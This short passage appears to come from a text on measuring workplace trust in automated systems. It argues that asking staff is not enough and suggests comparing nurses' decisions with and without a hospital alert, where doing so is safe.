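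Asking staff directly is not enough if the employer wants to know whether they follow wrong advice, or whether they would use the system without being told to. Sometimes the employer doesn't need to ask about trust at all. For example, a hospital that only wants to know whether an alert changes what nurses do can, if it is safe, show the alert for some patients and not for others, and compare the nurses' decisions.
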